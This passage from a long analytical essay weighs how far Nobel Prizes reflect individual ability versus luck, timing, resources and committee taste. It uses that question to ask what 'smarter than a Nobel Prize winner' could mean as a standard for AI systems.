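In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found a pattern in when 20,040 scientists, as well as artists and film directors, produced their best work. A scientist's best paper could come at any point in their career, and so could the second best, but the two tended to come close together. They were next to each other 1.57 times as often as chance would predict. The clustering disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the papers.

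Their explanation is a streak, a period in which a person works above her usual level. In the model, her average log impact is $\Gamma_0$ for most of her career but rises to $\Gamma_H$ for a few years before dropping back. About 90% of scientists had at least one streak, and 68% of those had only one. A streak typically lasted 3.7 years and began at a random point in the career. During it, people published better papers, but not more of them. This is compatible with the random-impact rule, because a streak that starts at random puts the best papers at random positions too. However, the timing of streaks may be less random than Liu and colleagues thought. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, which uses data on over 100,000 scientists, reports that runs of successful papers are concentrated early and late in careers.

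Li and colleagues found that laureates had an average of 1.93 hot streaks, which typically lasted 5.2 years. About 88% of prize-winning works were produced during a hot streak. A second streak is useful evidence of ability because it is less likely than a single success to result from one lucky choice of topic.

A streak in a laureate's career could come from a period of unusual insight, one good idea that takes five papers to work out, or a few years with an excellent collaborator. Whatever the cause, "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" could mean smarter than the laureate was in her best five years or in the other thirty, which are quite different standards.

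### The "talent versus luck" simulation

A well-known simulation seems to show that luck matters far more than the career records suggest. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulates 1,000 people whose talent averages 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone starts with 10 units of success. Over 40 simulated years, 500 events, half lucky and half unlucky, move at random and sometimes hit people. An unlucky event halves a person's success, regardless of talent. A lucky event doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

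In one typical run, the most successful person finished with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Over 10,000 runs, the most successful person's talent averaged 0.667. In a set of 100 runs, people with a talent above 0.8 won only 3% of the time, though they make up about 2% of the population on a normal curve.

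These results follow from the simulation's rules, which nobody fitted to real careers. A person one standard deviation above average in talent uses 70% of her lucky events instead of 60%, which is a small advantage when the number of lucky events ranges from none to ten. In the simulation, talent can't attract opportunities or prevent misfortunes. Pluchino and colleagues also classify having an innovative idea as a lucky event that happens in someone's brain. That counts much of research originality as luck from the start, so we can't use the simulation to measure how much originality matters.

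The simulation does show that very unequal success can arise from fairly equal talent when gains multiply, and that the most successful person needn't be the most talented. The example of A and the twenty Bs shows the same with numbers from real publications. Talent still helped in the simulation, where the most talented people ended with about 63 units on average and people of average talent with about 33.

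### People who won twice

Amodei claims that a tiny number of researchers discover the major tools and techniques of biology, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, and that they are "often the same people repeatedly", which suggests "skill and not random search". He also argues that many of these discoveries were possible years earlier and that the successful projects were often small. He concludes that many more talented, creative researchers could raise the rate of discovery tenfold or more.

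Repeat Nobel Prizes offer a crude test. By the end of 2025, four people had won two of the science prizes:

- Marie Curie, physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911
- John Bardeen, physics in 1956 and 1972
- Frederick Sanger, chemistry in 1958 and 1980
- Barry Sharpless, chemistry in 2001 and 2022

Pauling also won twice, but his second was the Peace Prize.

Some people would win twice even if the committees picked winners at random. $L$ laureates make about $L^2/2$ pairs of awards. If $M$ candidates are all equally likely to win, each pair has a one in $M$ chance of going to the same person, so the expected number of repeat winners is about $L^2/(2M)$. The 590 laureates up to 2016 make about 174,000 pairs, and three people had won twice by then.

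| Equally likely candidates | Expected repeat winners | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | almost certain |
| 50,000 | 3.5 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | 0.08% |

The result depends almost entirely on who counts as a candidate. Three repeat winners would be surprisingly few among 10,000 serious candidates over the whole period, but very hard to attribute to chance among a million. A million is plausible for three fields over more than a century, given that the Physical Review journals alone had almost 237,000 authors. The awards since 2016 raise the expected numbers by about a quarter, and Sharpless's second prize raises the number of repeat winners to four, which changes little.

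If the pool was that large, some people must have had much better chances than others. With unequal chances, the expected number becomes

$$\frac{L^2}{2M}(1 + v^2)$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' chances divided by their mean. Three repeats among a million candidates would need $1 + v^2$ to be about 17. Differences in $Q$ could supply some of this. In a population with one A for every twenty Bs, where A is eight times as likely as a B to write the best paper, the factor is 2.3. Larger differences in $Q$ would push it higher.

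But any lasting inequality would have the same effect. The factor would also be about 17 if 58,000 of the million had equal chances and everyone else had none, whether those 58,000 were the cleverest or worked in the best laboratories. Reputation could also contribute, if nominators look first to names they know. Even random search produces repeats if some people search much more than others. Amodei's contrast between skill and random search therefore leaves out several possibilities.

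Repeat prizes can also come from a small field or a single line of work. Curie won both of hers when there were far fewer scientists to compete with, and both were for work on radioactivity. Long delays make repeats rarer, since decades can pass between a discovery and its prize, leaving little time for another. A committee may also prefer to honour somebody new. Four double winners are therefore weak evidence for either ability or luck.

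Amodei's claim is about discoveries, for which prizes are only a proxy. Nobody has won the medicine prize twice, but Sanger fits Amodei's description very well. He worked out how to sequence proteins and later DNA, and both methods became basic tools of biology. Laureates' high early hit rates and second hot streaks are better evidence for the claim than the number of double winners, because they are drawn from hundreds of careers.

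Repeat successes are most informative when the person's circumstances changed between them. Bardeen shared his first prize with Shockley and Walter Brattain for their work on the transistor at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research laboratory. He then moved to the University of Illinois and, with two younger colleagues, explained superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. His employer, his collaborators and the problem had all changed, so the most likely explanation is that Bardeen himself had a lasting advantage, although the reputation he had already earned may also have helped.

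## Evidence that timing and resources shape discovery

Bardeen shared his first Nobel Prize for work on the transistor at Bell Labs. Two physicists working near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, also invented the transistor within about a year, so the world would probably have had it almost as soon if Bell Labs had failed. This is an example of *multiple discovery*, in which separate people or groups independently make the same discovery. If most great discoveries are multiple discoveries, they may depend more on what was known at the time than on who made them.

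### From a list of inventions to a theory

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, sociologists at Columbia University, published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Kelly (2010) says in *What Technology Wants* that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six to the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

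The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, with a list of 264 "multiples", discoveries that more than one person made independently. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. He thought that in many of these apparent exceptions, others would have made the same discovery if someone had not published first. The historian John Hedley Brooke finds one of Merton's arguments fairly plausible, that scientists would have little reason to worry so much about priority if nobody else were close. Merton also pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that others later made without knowing of his work.

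Merton didn't think discoveries come automatically. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) points out that historians count the people who solved a problem but rarely those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people must work on one to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders gave only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

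The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, explains multiples by chance and ability, without inevitability. Suppose 1,000 researchers could make a particular discovery and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The expected number of discoverers, $m$, is 1, and the number who actually succeed, $k$, follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}$$

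With $m = 1$, nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person makes it 37% of the time, and two or more do so 26% of the time. Multiples are common in this model even though more than a third of possible discoveries never happen. Ability affects each person's chance, so a scientist with more or better ideas will make more discoveries, including more that other people also make.

With $m = 1$, only about one multiple in 70 should have five or more discoverers. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared the Poisson curve with Merton's cases, 1,434 cases that Simonton collected, a set of protein structures, and their own sample of influential papers. All four had more discoveries with many independent discoverers than the curve predicts. This counts against the simplest version of the model, but chance could still play the role Simonton proposes. If some problems attract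 ten researchers and others attract 10,000, $m$ varies from problem to problem, and we should expect a long tail.

### Credit for a discovery that others would have made

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither was indispensable to it. If either had died in childhood, calculus would have been delayed at most by the years between their discoveries. But this doesn't show that many people could have invented it, because the two may have been the best mathematicians alive.

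In his account of genius, Merton argued that a great scientist is the "functional equivalent" of many other scientists. If a physicist makes thirty discoveries, and thirty other people each independently make a different one of them, then all the discoveries would have been made without her, but it would have taken thirty people to do her work.

A discovery that nobody else would have made isn't necessarily a sign of great ability either. Without Toth, the fictional biochemist, her enzyme might have gone undiscovered for decades, but largely because nobody else's freezer had failed in the same way. How often people independently make the same discovery is therefore much better evidence of how replaceable discoverers are than of how clever they are.

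### Why lists of multiples mislead

Ogburn and Thomas looked for multiples and found 148, but they didn't count the inventions that had only one inventor. A list like theirs shows that multiples happen without showing how often. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that could supply the missing denominator:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%.
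- Among protein structures, 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer.
- Among US patents, legal disputes over who invented first involved only about 0.02% of applications.

If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is a constant $p$ per year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is $(1-p)^{20}$. With $p$ at 2.5%, that chance is 60%, and the median wait for a second discoverer is 27 years. That rate is for ordinary work, and important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy suggests 10% as an example for important papers, which would lower the chance of a 20-year gap to 12% and the median wait to under seven years.

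Clancy concludes that if one scientist misses an idea, others are likely to find it when people can see in advance that it will be important, but much less likely to when its importance becomes clear only afterwards. The importance of DNA's structure was clear in advance, since several groups were racing to find it. Toth's colleagues thought her culture was contamination, so its importance was recognized only later. Prizes go to both kinds of discovery, so laureates probably differ a great deal in how replaceable they were.

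A list of multiple discoveries can also mislead by treating different achievements as the same one. Li, Lin and Wu searched for multiples automatically by looking for highly cited papers that had high disruption scores and had displaced the same older work. But almost four in ten of the papers with the highest disruption scores didn't share a field label with the work they displaced. One of their examples is the double helix, which they credit independently to James Watson and Francis Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data, so the two groups' results weren't fully independent.

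The same method can miss real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that when two papers announce the same breakthrough, a single citation from one to the other can move the citing paper's disruption score from the maximum to the minimum. The ten landmark papers whose disruption scores differed most from their scores on Kim, Kojaku and Ahn's own measure all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs. Some of these pairs were independent discoveries, but others were two papers by the same authors.

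### Scientists cut off by the First World War

If discoveries depend on the state of knowledge, a scientist who loses access to the latest work should do worse, even though she is as clever as before. The First World War provided a test. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, if at all, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell 85% from its pre-war level, according to Clancy. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies.

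In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. World War I disrupted everyone's work, but it cut off only the first group's main source of ideas. The difference between the two groups' changes in output is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much that source contributed to output. They explain in a VoxEU article that a simple correlation wouldn't have been enough, because highly productive scientists tend to cite one another anyway.

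After 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell twice as much among those who depended on the top 1% of research as among those who depended on the top 3%. Wartime hostility could have affected who nominated whom for a Nobel Prize, but it is less likely to explain the drop in new terms.

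The same cut in access to foreign work reduced the output of the most prolific scientists by the largest absolute amount. This suggests that ability and access multiply each other. It doesn't show that prolific scientists depended more on foreign work in proportion to their output. If everyone lost a fifth of their papers, somebody who writes ten would lose two, and somebody who writes two would lose less than half a paper.

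Isolation also changed what people worked on. Paper titles from the two sides grew less alike every year until the war ended. Mathematics diverged in a similar way during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. Then he got help from a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had worked extensively on such problems. If discoveries simply followed from the spirit of the age, two large, capable communities shouldn't have diverged so much. However, the most important results may have crossed the border, or both sides may have found them.

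### Losing people and losing buildings

Resources include colleagues and laboratories as well as journals. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) estimates the value of the first two in Germany from two disasters that had little to do with the quality of a department's research. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, many of them Jewish, from 1933, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings.

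Waldinger found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments later recovered. On a normal curve, these drops would take an average department to about the 42nd and 48th percentiles, respectively. Waldinger suggests that a university that wants more research may do well to spend on attracting good scientists.

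This is some of the best evidence that people matter more than facilities, but part of the effect is just the loss of the dismissed scientist's own papers. His students, contacts and practical knowledge of how to run an experiment are lost too. The study therefore measures the value of a trained scientist, and intellect is only part of that value. The result might be quite different in a field that depends on one enormous instrument.

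### The cost of coming second

Timing can affect recognition even when two teams do equally good work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied races to determine protein structures. Teams deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence, before their paper comes out, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had independently solved closely related proteins and which published first. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports more than 1,600 such races between 1999 and 2017.

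The losing teams received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 79 for every 100 the winners received, which is 44% of the total. They also published in top journals less often. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Hill and Stein report that the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all.

A Nobel Prize can have at most three winners, so the fourth person to reach a result gets no share of it, whether she was a week late or ten years late. In the Q model, such bad luck averages out over a career, but a prize for one discovery doesn't allow for that. Prizes are therefore a worse guide than citation records to which of several rivals was the better scientist.

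### The families that laureates come from

Most people never get the chance to compete for a major discovery. In *Access to Opportunity in the Sciences*, Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) collected data on the childhoods of science laureates and found that the average laureate grew up in a household at the 87th to 90th percentile of socioeconomic status. Novosad explains in Design Observer's *I'm looking for a dad in finance* (2024) that if talent were spread evenly across families and everyone had the same opportunities, laureates would come from random households. The average would then be the 50th percentile.

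The assumption about talent makes a large difference. If every child had the same opportunities but research ability had a correlation of 0.3 with the parents' position, the average laureate's family would still be at about the 85th percentile. This happens even with such a weak correlation because laureates are so exceptional, at perhaps one person in a million. So we can't tell from the percentile alone how much of the gap comes from unequal opportunity. That correlation could also come from better schools and more books at home, which are themselves opportunities.

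Changes over time are more informative, because the inheritance of talent can't have changed much in a century. Chemistry World reports that the average winner's family was at the 92nd income percentile in 1901 and is at the 85th today. Some of that change may reflect the rise of American science, since Novosad and colleagues found lower barriers for Americans. They also found higher barriers for women, which are hard to explain by inherited talent because girls and boys grow up in the same families.

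Differences between countries are even larger and have barely narrowed. *Making the most of world talent for science?* found that Nobel Prize and Fields Medal winners from less developed countries made their breakthroughs at a later age on average, perhaps because they needed longer to reach a good laboratory. Many others with the same ability presumably never reached one.

### Apprentices of earlier laureates

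In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972 had been students, postdocs or junior collaborators of an older laureate. Many told her they had learned a standard of work and a sense of which problems were worth solving, more than a body of facts.

Either training or selection could produce this pattern. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 young scientists, 100 train with laureates. Each of the 100 has a 5% chance of winning a prize, and each of the rest has a 0.05% chance. On average, about five winners would come from each group, so about half the winners would be apprentices. The figures would be the same if laureates picked the 100 most gifted applicants and taught them nothing, or if they picked at random and their teaching raised their apprentices' chances a hundredfold.

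Apprenticeships combine training with selection. Good students seek out good laboratories, and those laboratories choose among them. A famous supervisor can also help a former student get jobs and nominations. Researchers could separate training from selection by comparing students admitted to the same laboratory who lost their supervisor to an unexpected death or dismissal with those who did not. Without such a comparison, Zuckerman's count shows that the scientific elite is closely connected, but not why.

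### Age and the state of the field

Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age dynamics in scientific creativity*, found that the age at which laureates did their prizewinning work varied much more between periods than between fields. If age mattered mainly because of how the brain develops, that age should be fairly stable over time.

The share of physics laureates who did their prizewinning work by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934, according to Kellogg School of Management (2011). Both shares then declined for the rest of the century. The manuscript of *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* gives a mean age of 48 for prizewinning work in physics since 1980. In chemistry, early achievement declined more steadily, and in medicine only work done before 30 became clearly rarer.

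The period when physicists made great contributions at a young age coincided with the development of quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he worked out its first complete version in 1925. Much of the older physics was little help with the new problems, so young theorists had less to learn before they could contribute. Great contributions in physics were most likely to be theoretical in 1933. Jones and Weinberg attribute the later rise in age to longer training and a shift towards experiments, which reward accumulated knowledge. Scientific American reports that they think another scientific revolution could lower the age again.

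The average age of working scientists may also have risen, which by itself would make older laureates more common. But that wouldn't easily explain why the pattern follows the amount of theory and the length of training in each field. A physicist with Heisenberg's mind might have done prize-winning work at 23 in 1925 but still have been a graduate student at that age in 1985.

### The case for individual ability

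These findings are consistent with ability mattering a good deal. Thousands of physicists in the 1920s read much the same journals as Heisenberg, yet very few contributed anything comparable. Even when the groundwork for an idea is widely known, the idea still needs somebody who can recognise it. Some of what looks like good timing is also good judgement, because noticing that a problem has become solvable is a skill.

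Late discoveries are some evidence against the view that discovery depends entirely on timing. If Amodei is right that many major advances in biology could have been made years earlier, the preconditions were in place but the right person had not yet worked on the problem. Clancy's calculation also supports this, since at ordinary rates of rediscovery an idea can remain available for decades without anyone finding it.

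Laureates may have had exceptional ability even though access was unequal. Millions of people grew up with the advantage that a child from the 90th percentile had over a child from the 40th, but only a few hundred won science prizes. The wartime evidence suggests that opportunity makes ability more productive but doesn't replace it. On this view, opportunity and timing determine who gets to compete, and ability still strongly influences who wins among people with similar chances.

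This argument is strong, and probably right about people in similar positions. But laureates usually held much better positions than most of those who didn't win, so a laureate's discovery is weaker evidence of her intellect than a comparison with equally well-placed colleagues would be.

### What would have to be equal between a laureate and an AI

The same-position reading puts the AI in Toth's laboratory in 1991, and the evidence from the First World War suggests that the comparison must also control for what each of them has read. A system that had read every paper published by 1991 would have an advantage over Toth that isn't obviously intelligence. Restricting the system to the papers she knew would test what each can do with the same information. Giving her a very good research librarian instead would leave the system the benefit of having read everything, which may be what its owner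 cares about.

How to treat training is less clear. Toth's years as a student made her the scientist she was, and nobody would ask her to give them up. A sensible rule would be to count whatever happened before the project began as part of the competitor and whatever happens afterwards as part of the position. Under this rule, the system keeps its training, as long as none of the training material dates from after 1991, and both competitors get the same access to colleagues who can tell them when an idea is bad.

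Rivals should matter less. If another laboratory finds the enzyme a month before Toth did, she may lose her prize, but she has solved the problem just as well. The AI should therefore get credit for reaching the result, even if it would not have come first.

A fair comparison would need problems from several fields and periods, because what leads to discovery differs between fields and changes over time. A system might do very well on the physics of 1925, when a theorist could make a lot of progress with pencil and paper, but fail on work that needs long and costly measurement, such as detecting neutrinos with IceCube at the South Pole.

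Luck is the hardest condition to equalise. We know about Toth because her project succeeded, but if she started again from the same Monday morning in 1991, she might find the enzyme only 30% of the time. An AI that found it in 40% of its attempts would be better than Toth, even though it usually failed. We can't measure Toth's success rate because we can't rerun her project a hundred times, as we can with an AI. The nearest substitute is to give the same problem to many good biochemists, including those who would have thrown the culture away, and see how many succeed.

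## What the Nobel committees choose to reward

Even a great discovery wins a Nobel Prize only if a small group of Swedish scientists decides it deserves one. Their choices have depended a good deal on which kinds of science they understood and admired.

### From nomination to vote

Nobody can apply for the prize. Each autumn the physics committee asks about 3,000 researchers for nominations, as one of its members explains in The Conversation's *I helped select the Nobel laureates in physics*. Former laureates, members of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and physics professors in the Nordic countries are asked every year, while other universities are asked in turn.

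The physics committee picks out promising areas and asks outside experts for reports on them. It normally has five members, who serve for at most nine years and hold about ten full-day meetings a year, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The nomination and decision process*. The committee recommends a winner to the Academy's physics section, which can propose someone else. In early October the whole Academy votes, and its secretary general phones the winners straight afterwards. The chemistry prize follows the same process. The Nobel Assembly at the Karolinska Institute awards the medicine prize. Under the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes of the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet*, a nomination for that prize lapses unless the work is selected for a special investigation.

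One nomination from a qualified person is enough to make somebody a candidate, and the committee needn't favour whoever has the most nominations. Nobody can appeal the decision. The Nobel Foundation's statutes keep the papers secret for at least 50 years and bar disagreements from the record, so historians have had to reconstruct the arguments from letters and diaries as well as the official reports.

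### What the archives show about taste

Physics Today's *How Nobel favorites have fared* (2017) compares the nominators' favourites with the winners from 1901 to 1966. A favourite won at least a share of the prize in only 29 of the 60 years in which the Academy awarded one. The clearest favourite of the period was the French mathematician and theorist Henri Poincaré, whom 59% of nominators named in 1910. Johannes van der Waals, who had one nomination that year, won instead for research he had done mostly in the 1870s. Nils Dalén, a Swede who received one nomination in his life, won in 1912 for an automatic lighthouse when the Academy overruled its own committee.

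The historian Robert Marc Friedman attributes many of these choices to the committee's preference for precise measurement over theory. The best-documented case is Einstein's, which Friedman recounts in *Einstein and the Nobel Committee* (2005). Einstein led the nominations in 1920, but the prize went to Charles-Edouard Guillaume, the director of the international bureau of weights and measures, who had accidentally found a nickel-steel alloy that hardly reacts to changes in its surroundings. In 1921 some nominators found it difficult to consider anyone ahead of Einstein. But Allvar Gullstrand, a committee member who didn't understand relativity, wrote a fifty-page report against it. The committee agreed with him, and the Academy awarded no physics prize that year.

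Carl Wilhelm Oseen, a theoretical physicist who joined the committee in 1922, got round the problem by proposing Einstein for the law of the photoelectric effect, which relates the frequency of light to the energy of the electrons it knocks out of a metal. Experiments had confirmed the law, and Oseen carefully distinguished it from Einstein's theory that light comes in particles, which few physicists accepted. The committee agreed, and Einstein received the 1921 prize a year late. The Academy then insisted that his diploma not mention relativity, according to Advanced Science News' *The dramatic story behind general relativity’s Nobel Prize snub* (2022).

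Gullstrand was a Nobel laureate himself, having won the 1911 medicine prize for his work on the optics of the eye. Though clearly brilliant, he spent most of a year on relativity without mastering it. His case is a reason for caution in using "a Nobel Prize winner" as a standard across several fields, since a laureate in one field may struggle in another.

A committee that ignores the nominators' favourite may still be choosing well, because nominators have biases too. *The Geography of Nobel Prize Selection*, a preprint on the years 1901 to 1975, finds that nominators chose people from their own country 4.85 times as often as expected, and 3.01 times in physics. Nearly all the French nominators backed Poincaré in 1910. Foreign laureates also supported him, so he was a strong candidate anyway, but 59% probably overstates his lead.

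Chemistry looks similar. The archive for 1901 to 1970 holds 4,325 nominations of 646 people, according to *How the Nobel Committee for Chemistry Has Shaped the Nobel Prize*. Guillermo Restrepo and Jeffrey Seeman, who studied these nominations, told Chemistry World that they did not appear to influence who won. The two researchers think the committee itself chose which branches of chemistry to honour.

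Gallotti and De Domenico (2019), in *Effects of homophily and academic reputation*, seem to contradict this. They mapped about 17,000 nominations and found that candidates backed by well-connected, prestigious nominators were more likely to win. Both results could be right if it matters who nominates a candidate but not how many people do. Or the prestigious nominators may have had no influence and simply recognised good work or shared the committee's tastes.

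The committee's choices later moved closer to those of the nominators. Nearly all the nominators' favourites from 1945 to 1966 eventually won. Lise Meitner, the favourite in 1947, never did. Neither did Jan Oort and Hendrik van de Hulst, joint favourites in 1960, who worked in astrophysics, a field the committee had decided decades earlier not to count as physics.

### Five fields with half the prizes

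Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack (2020), in *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields*, looked at which subjects win now. They chose one key paper for each science laureate from 1995 to 2017 and located it on a map of 63 million publications, which they divided into 114 fields. Only 36 fields had any share of a prize. Five fields had 52.4% of the prizes between them, although they publish only 10.2% of all papers:

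| Field | Share of prizes |
|---|---|
| Particle physics | 14.0% |
| Cell biology | 12.1% |
| Atomic physics | 10.9% |
| Neuroscience | 10.1% |
| Molecular chemistry | 5.3% |

The first of these findings is less striking than it sounds. The study covers 69 prizes, and if they were distributed at random among 114 equally likely fields, about 62 fields would still get none. The concentration at the top is much harder to explain by chance, because the top five fields in a random distribution would win only about a fifth of the prizes.

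Some of the classification is debatable. CERN Courier points out that "particle physics" includes the prizes for the cosmic microwave background, the accelerating expansion of the universe and gravitational waves. If all three counted as astronomy, the top five fields would still have about 48% of the prizes. Some of the 114 fields, such as law and medieval studies, have little to do with physics, chemistry or medicine, but more relevant fields such as oncology, virology and plant science also had no prize in those 23 years. Ioannidis and colleagues don't know whether nominators or committees cause the clustering, because the nominations are still secret.

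Other awards only partly fill the gaps. In *The missing Nobels*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and counted their winners by field. Physics and astronomy has about five winners a year for every thousand academics at leading American universities, compared with about 1.4 in computer science. Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who in 1973 designed the rules that let different computer networks exchange data, waited about three decades for their major prizes, and neither has a Nobel. An AI system whose best work was in computing or engineering would look worse on a count of prizes than one that did equally important work on subatomic particles.

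### The wait for a prize

In his will, Nobel asked for prizes to go to work done "during the preceding year". But the statutes allow a prize for older work if its significance has only recently become clear. James Chadwick won in 1935 for discovering the neutron in 1932. Henri Kagan shared the 2026 chemistry prize for a discovery he made in 1986, according to NDTV (2026). His co-winner, Kenso Soai, published a key study in 2003. The 2025 physics prize went to experiments from the mid-1980s, according to WPXI's *Three scientists at US universities win Nobel Prize in physics* (2025).

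A few cases can't establish how fast the average wait has grown, and some early laureates waited a long time too. Otto Stern did his famous experiment on the quantum behaviour of atoms in 1922 and received his prize in 1944. But waits are likely to lengthen if a field produces prizeworthy discoveries faster than the committee honours them. Suppose the field produces two a year and the committee honours one a year, oldest first. After 40 years the committee has reached the discoveries of year 20, so the wait is 20 years. After 80 years the wait is 40 years. A real committee doesn't work through a queue in order, but a growing backlog makes it likely that either the waits get longer or more people never win.

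The wait between a discovery and its prize makes Nobel prizes almost useless for measuring a system built this year. If a system makes a great discovery in 2026 and the wait is between 13 and 40 years, the prize will come between 2039 and 2066, when the system will be obsolete. Until then, its prize record will be the same as that of a system that discovered nothing. Some prizes come sooner, such as the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which came only a few years after the work. Early prizes are most likely where others can check a result and start using it quickly.

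The wait for the prize also makes direct comparisons unfair to AI. Other people have usually had decades to confirm a laureate's discovery and find uses for it. They haven't had time to do that for a discovery made last month, however good it is.

### The forty-first chair

The sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase "the forty-first chair" for the position of scientists who are as good as Nobel laureates but have no prize. The phrase refers to the French Academy, which has always limited itself to forty members and so never included Descartes, Molière or Proust. Lise Meitner is an obvious example among scientists. She received 29 nominations for the physics prize, but only Otto Hahn won a Nobel for the discovery of nuclear fission.

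Scientists who do prize-quality work but never win may outnumber the laureates. If ten people a year in some field do work of that quality and three of them win, then after 50 years the field has 150 laureates and 350 others who were just as good. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" would then mean smarter than a typical member of a group of 500, and the small number of laureates would make the standard look more exclusive than it is. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the publication records of laureates suggest that many other scientists match them.

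Merton also named the Matthew effect, the tendency for scientific recognition to go to people who already have it. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Popular Science's *The joys and sorrows of the Matthew Effect* gives an example from 1996. A British committee turned down a grant application from the chemist Harold Kroto. Two hours later the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that he had won a Nobel Prize, and the committee reversed its decision even though his proposal hadn't changed.

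The two effects together exaggerate the difference between winners and losers. When a committee chooses between two equally good chemists, the winner then finds it much easier to get money, students and attention. Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens between fields, as prizes attract funds to subjects that then produce more prizewinning work. A laureate's achievements after the prize are therefore poor evidence of how able she was before it.

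### One winner for IceCube

Francis Halzen of the University of Wisconsin–Madison won the entire 2026 physics prize for his part in IceCube, the neutrino observatory at the South Pole. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything. Very occasionally, one hits an atomic nucleus and produces a flash of light. Sensors can pick up these flashes in a large enough volume of clear material, and IceCube uses a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice.

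Halzen presented the idea in 1988, and the publication list on IceCube's *Francis Halzen* shows that he wrote that year's paper on detecting neutrinos in deep polar ice with another physicist, J. G. Learned. Richard Fitzgerald, the editor of Physics Today, therefore simplifies a little when he says in Ronald (2026), *Nobel Prize in physics awarded to Francis Halzen*, that hundreds of people built the observatory but "it all started with one person". The idea was clever, but it took the fewest resources of any part of the project. An AI system might have produced it in an afternoon, along with fifty other detector plans that nobody would build.

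Persistence explains much more of Halzen's success. A smaller detector called AMANDA, which the team finished in 2000, failed to find the high-energy neutrinos he was looking for. It might have been sensible to stop there, but construction of IceCube began in 2004 and ended in 2011. Within two years the observatory had detected 28 of these neutrinos. Halzen admits that at the start very few people thought it would work, "including myself". If the ice had been cloudier or the neutrinos rarer, the same persistence would have looked like stubbornness, as Gullstrand's does now.

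All of this required money, most of which came from the US National Science Foundation. Halzen is probably skilled at persuading a government to fund holes more than a kilometre deep at the South Pole, but most people wouldn't call that skill intellect. It also took an enormous amount of labour to drill the holes, calibrate the detector's 5,160 sensors on 86 cables, and separate a few dozen interesting flashes from a vast number of dull ones. Outlook India's *Francis Halzen Wins Nobel Physics Prize* (2026) puts the collaboration at about 450 physicists from 58 institutions in 14 countries.

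The last factor is convention. The Academy can honour at most three people, and it says it looks for the "key person(s)" who were the driving force behind a discovery. The statutes also allow it to open the prize to institutions, but the science prizes have always gone to individuals. This is normal for major awards. Agarwal and colleagues found that only four of the 784 awards made by 99 prizes from 2015 to 2024 involved teams, and two of those four named the leaders. If the Academy had honoured the whole collaboration, the neutrino discovery would be the same, but there would be no individual laureate to compare an AI with.

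Halzen may well deserve to be the sole winner, since a project can need hundreds of people and still depend on one of them. But his prize rewards a combination of an idea, decades of leadership and a successful gamble. An AI system that analysed IceCube's data better than all 450 physicists would have outperformed them at one part of the work, but that wouldn't show whether it would have kept going after AMANDA.

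### The case for the prize as a measure

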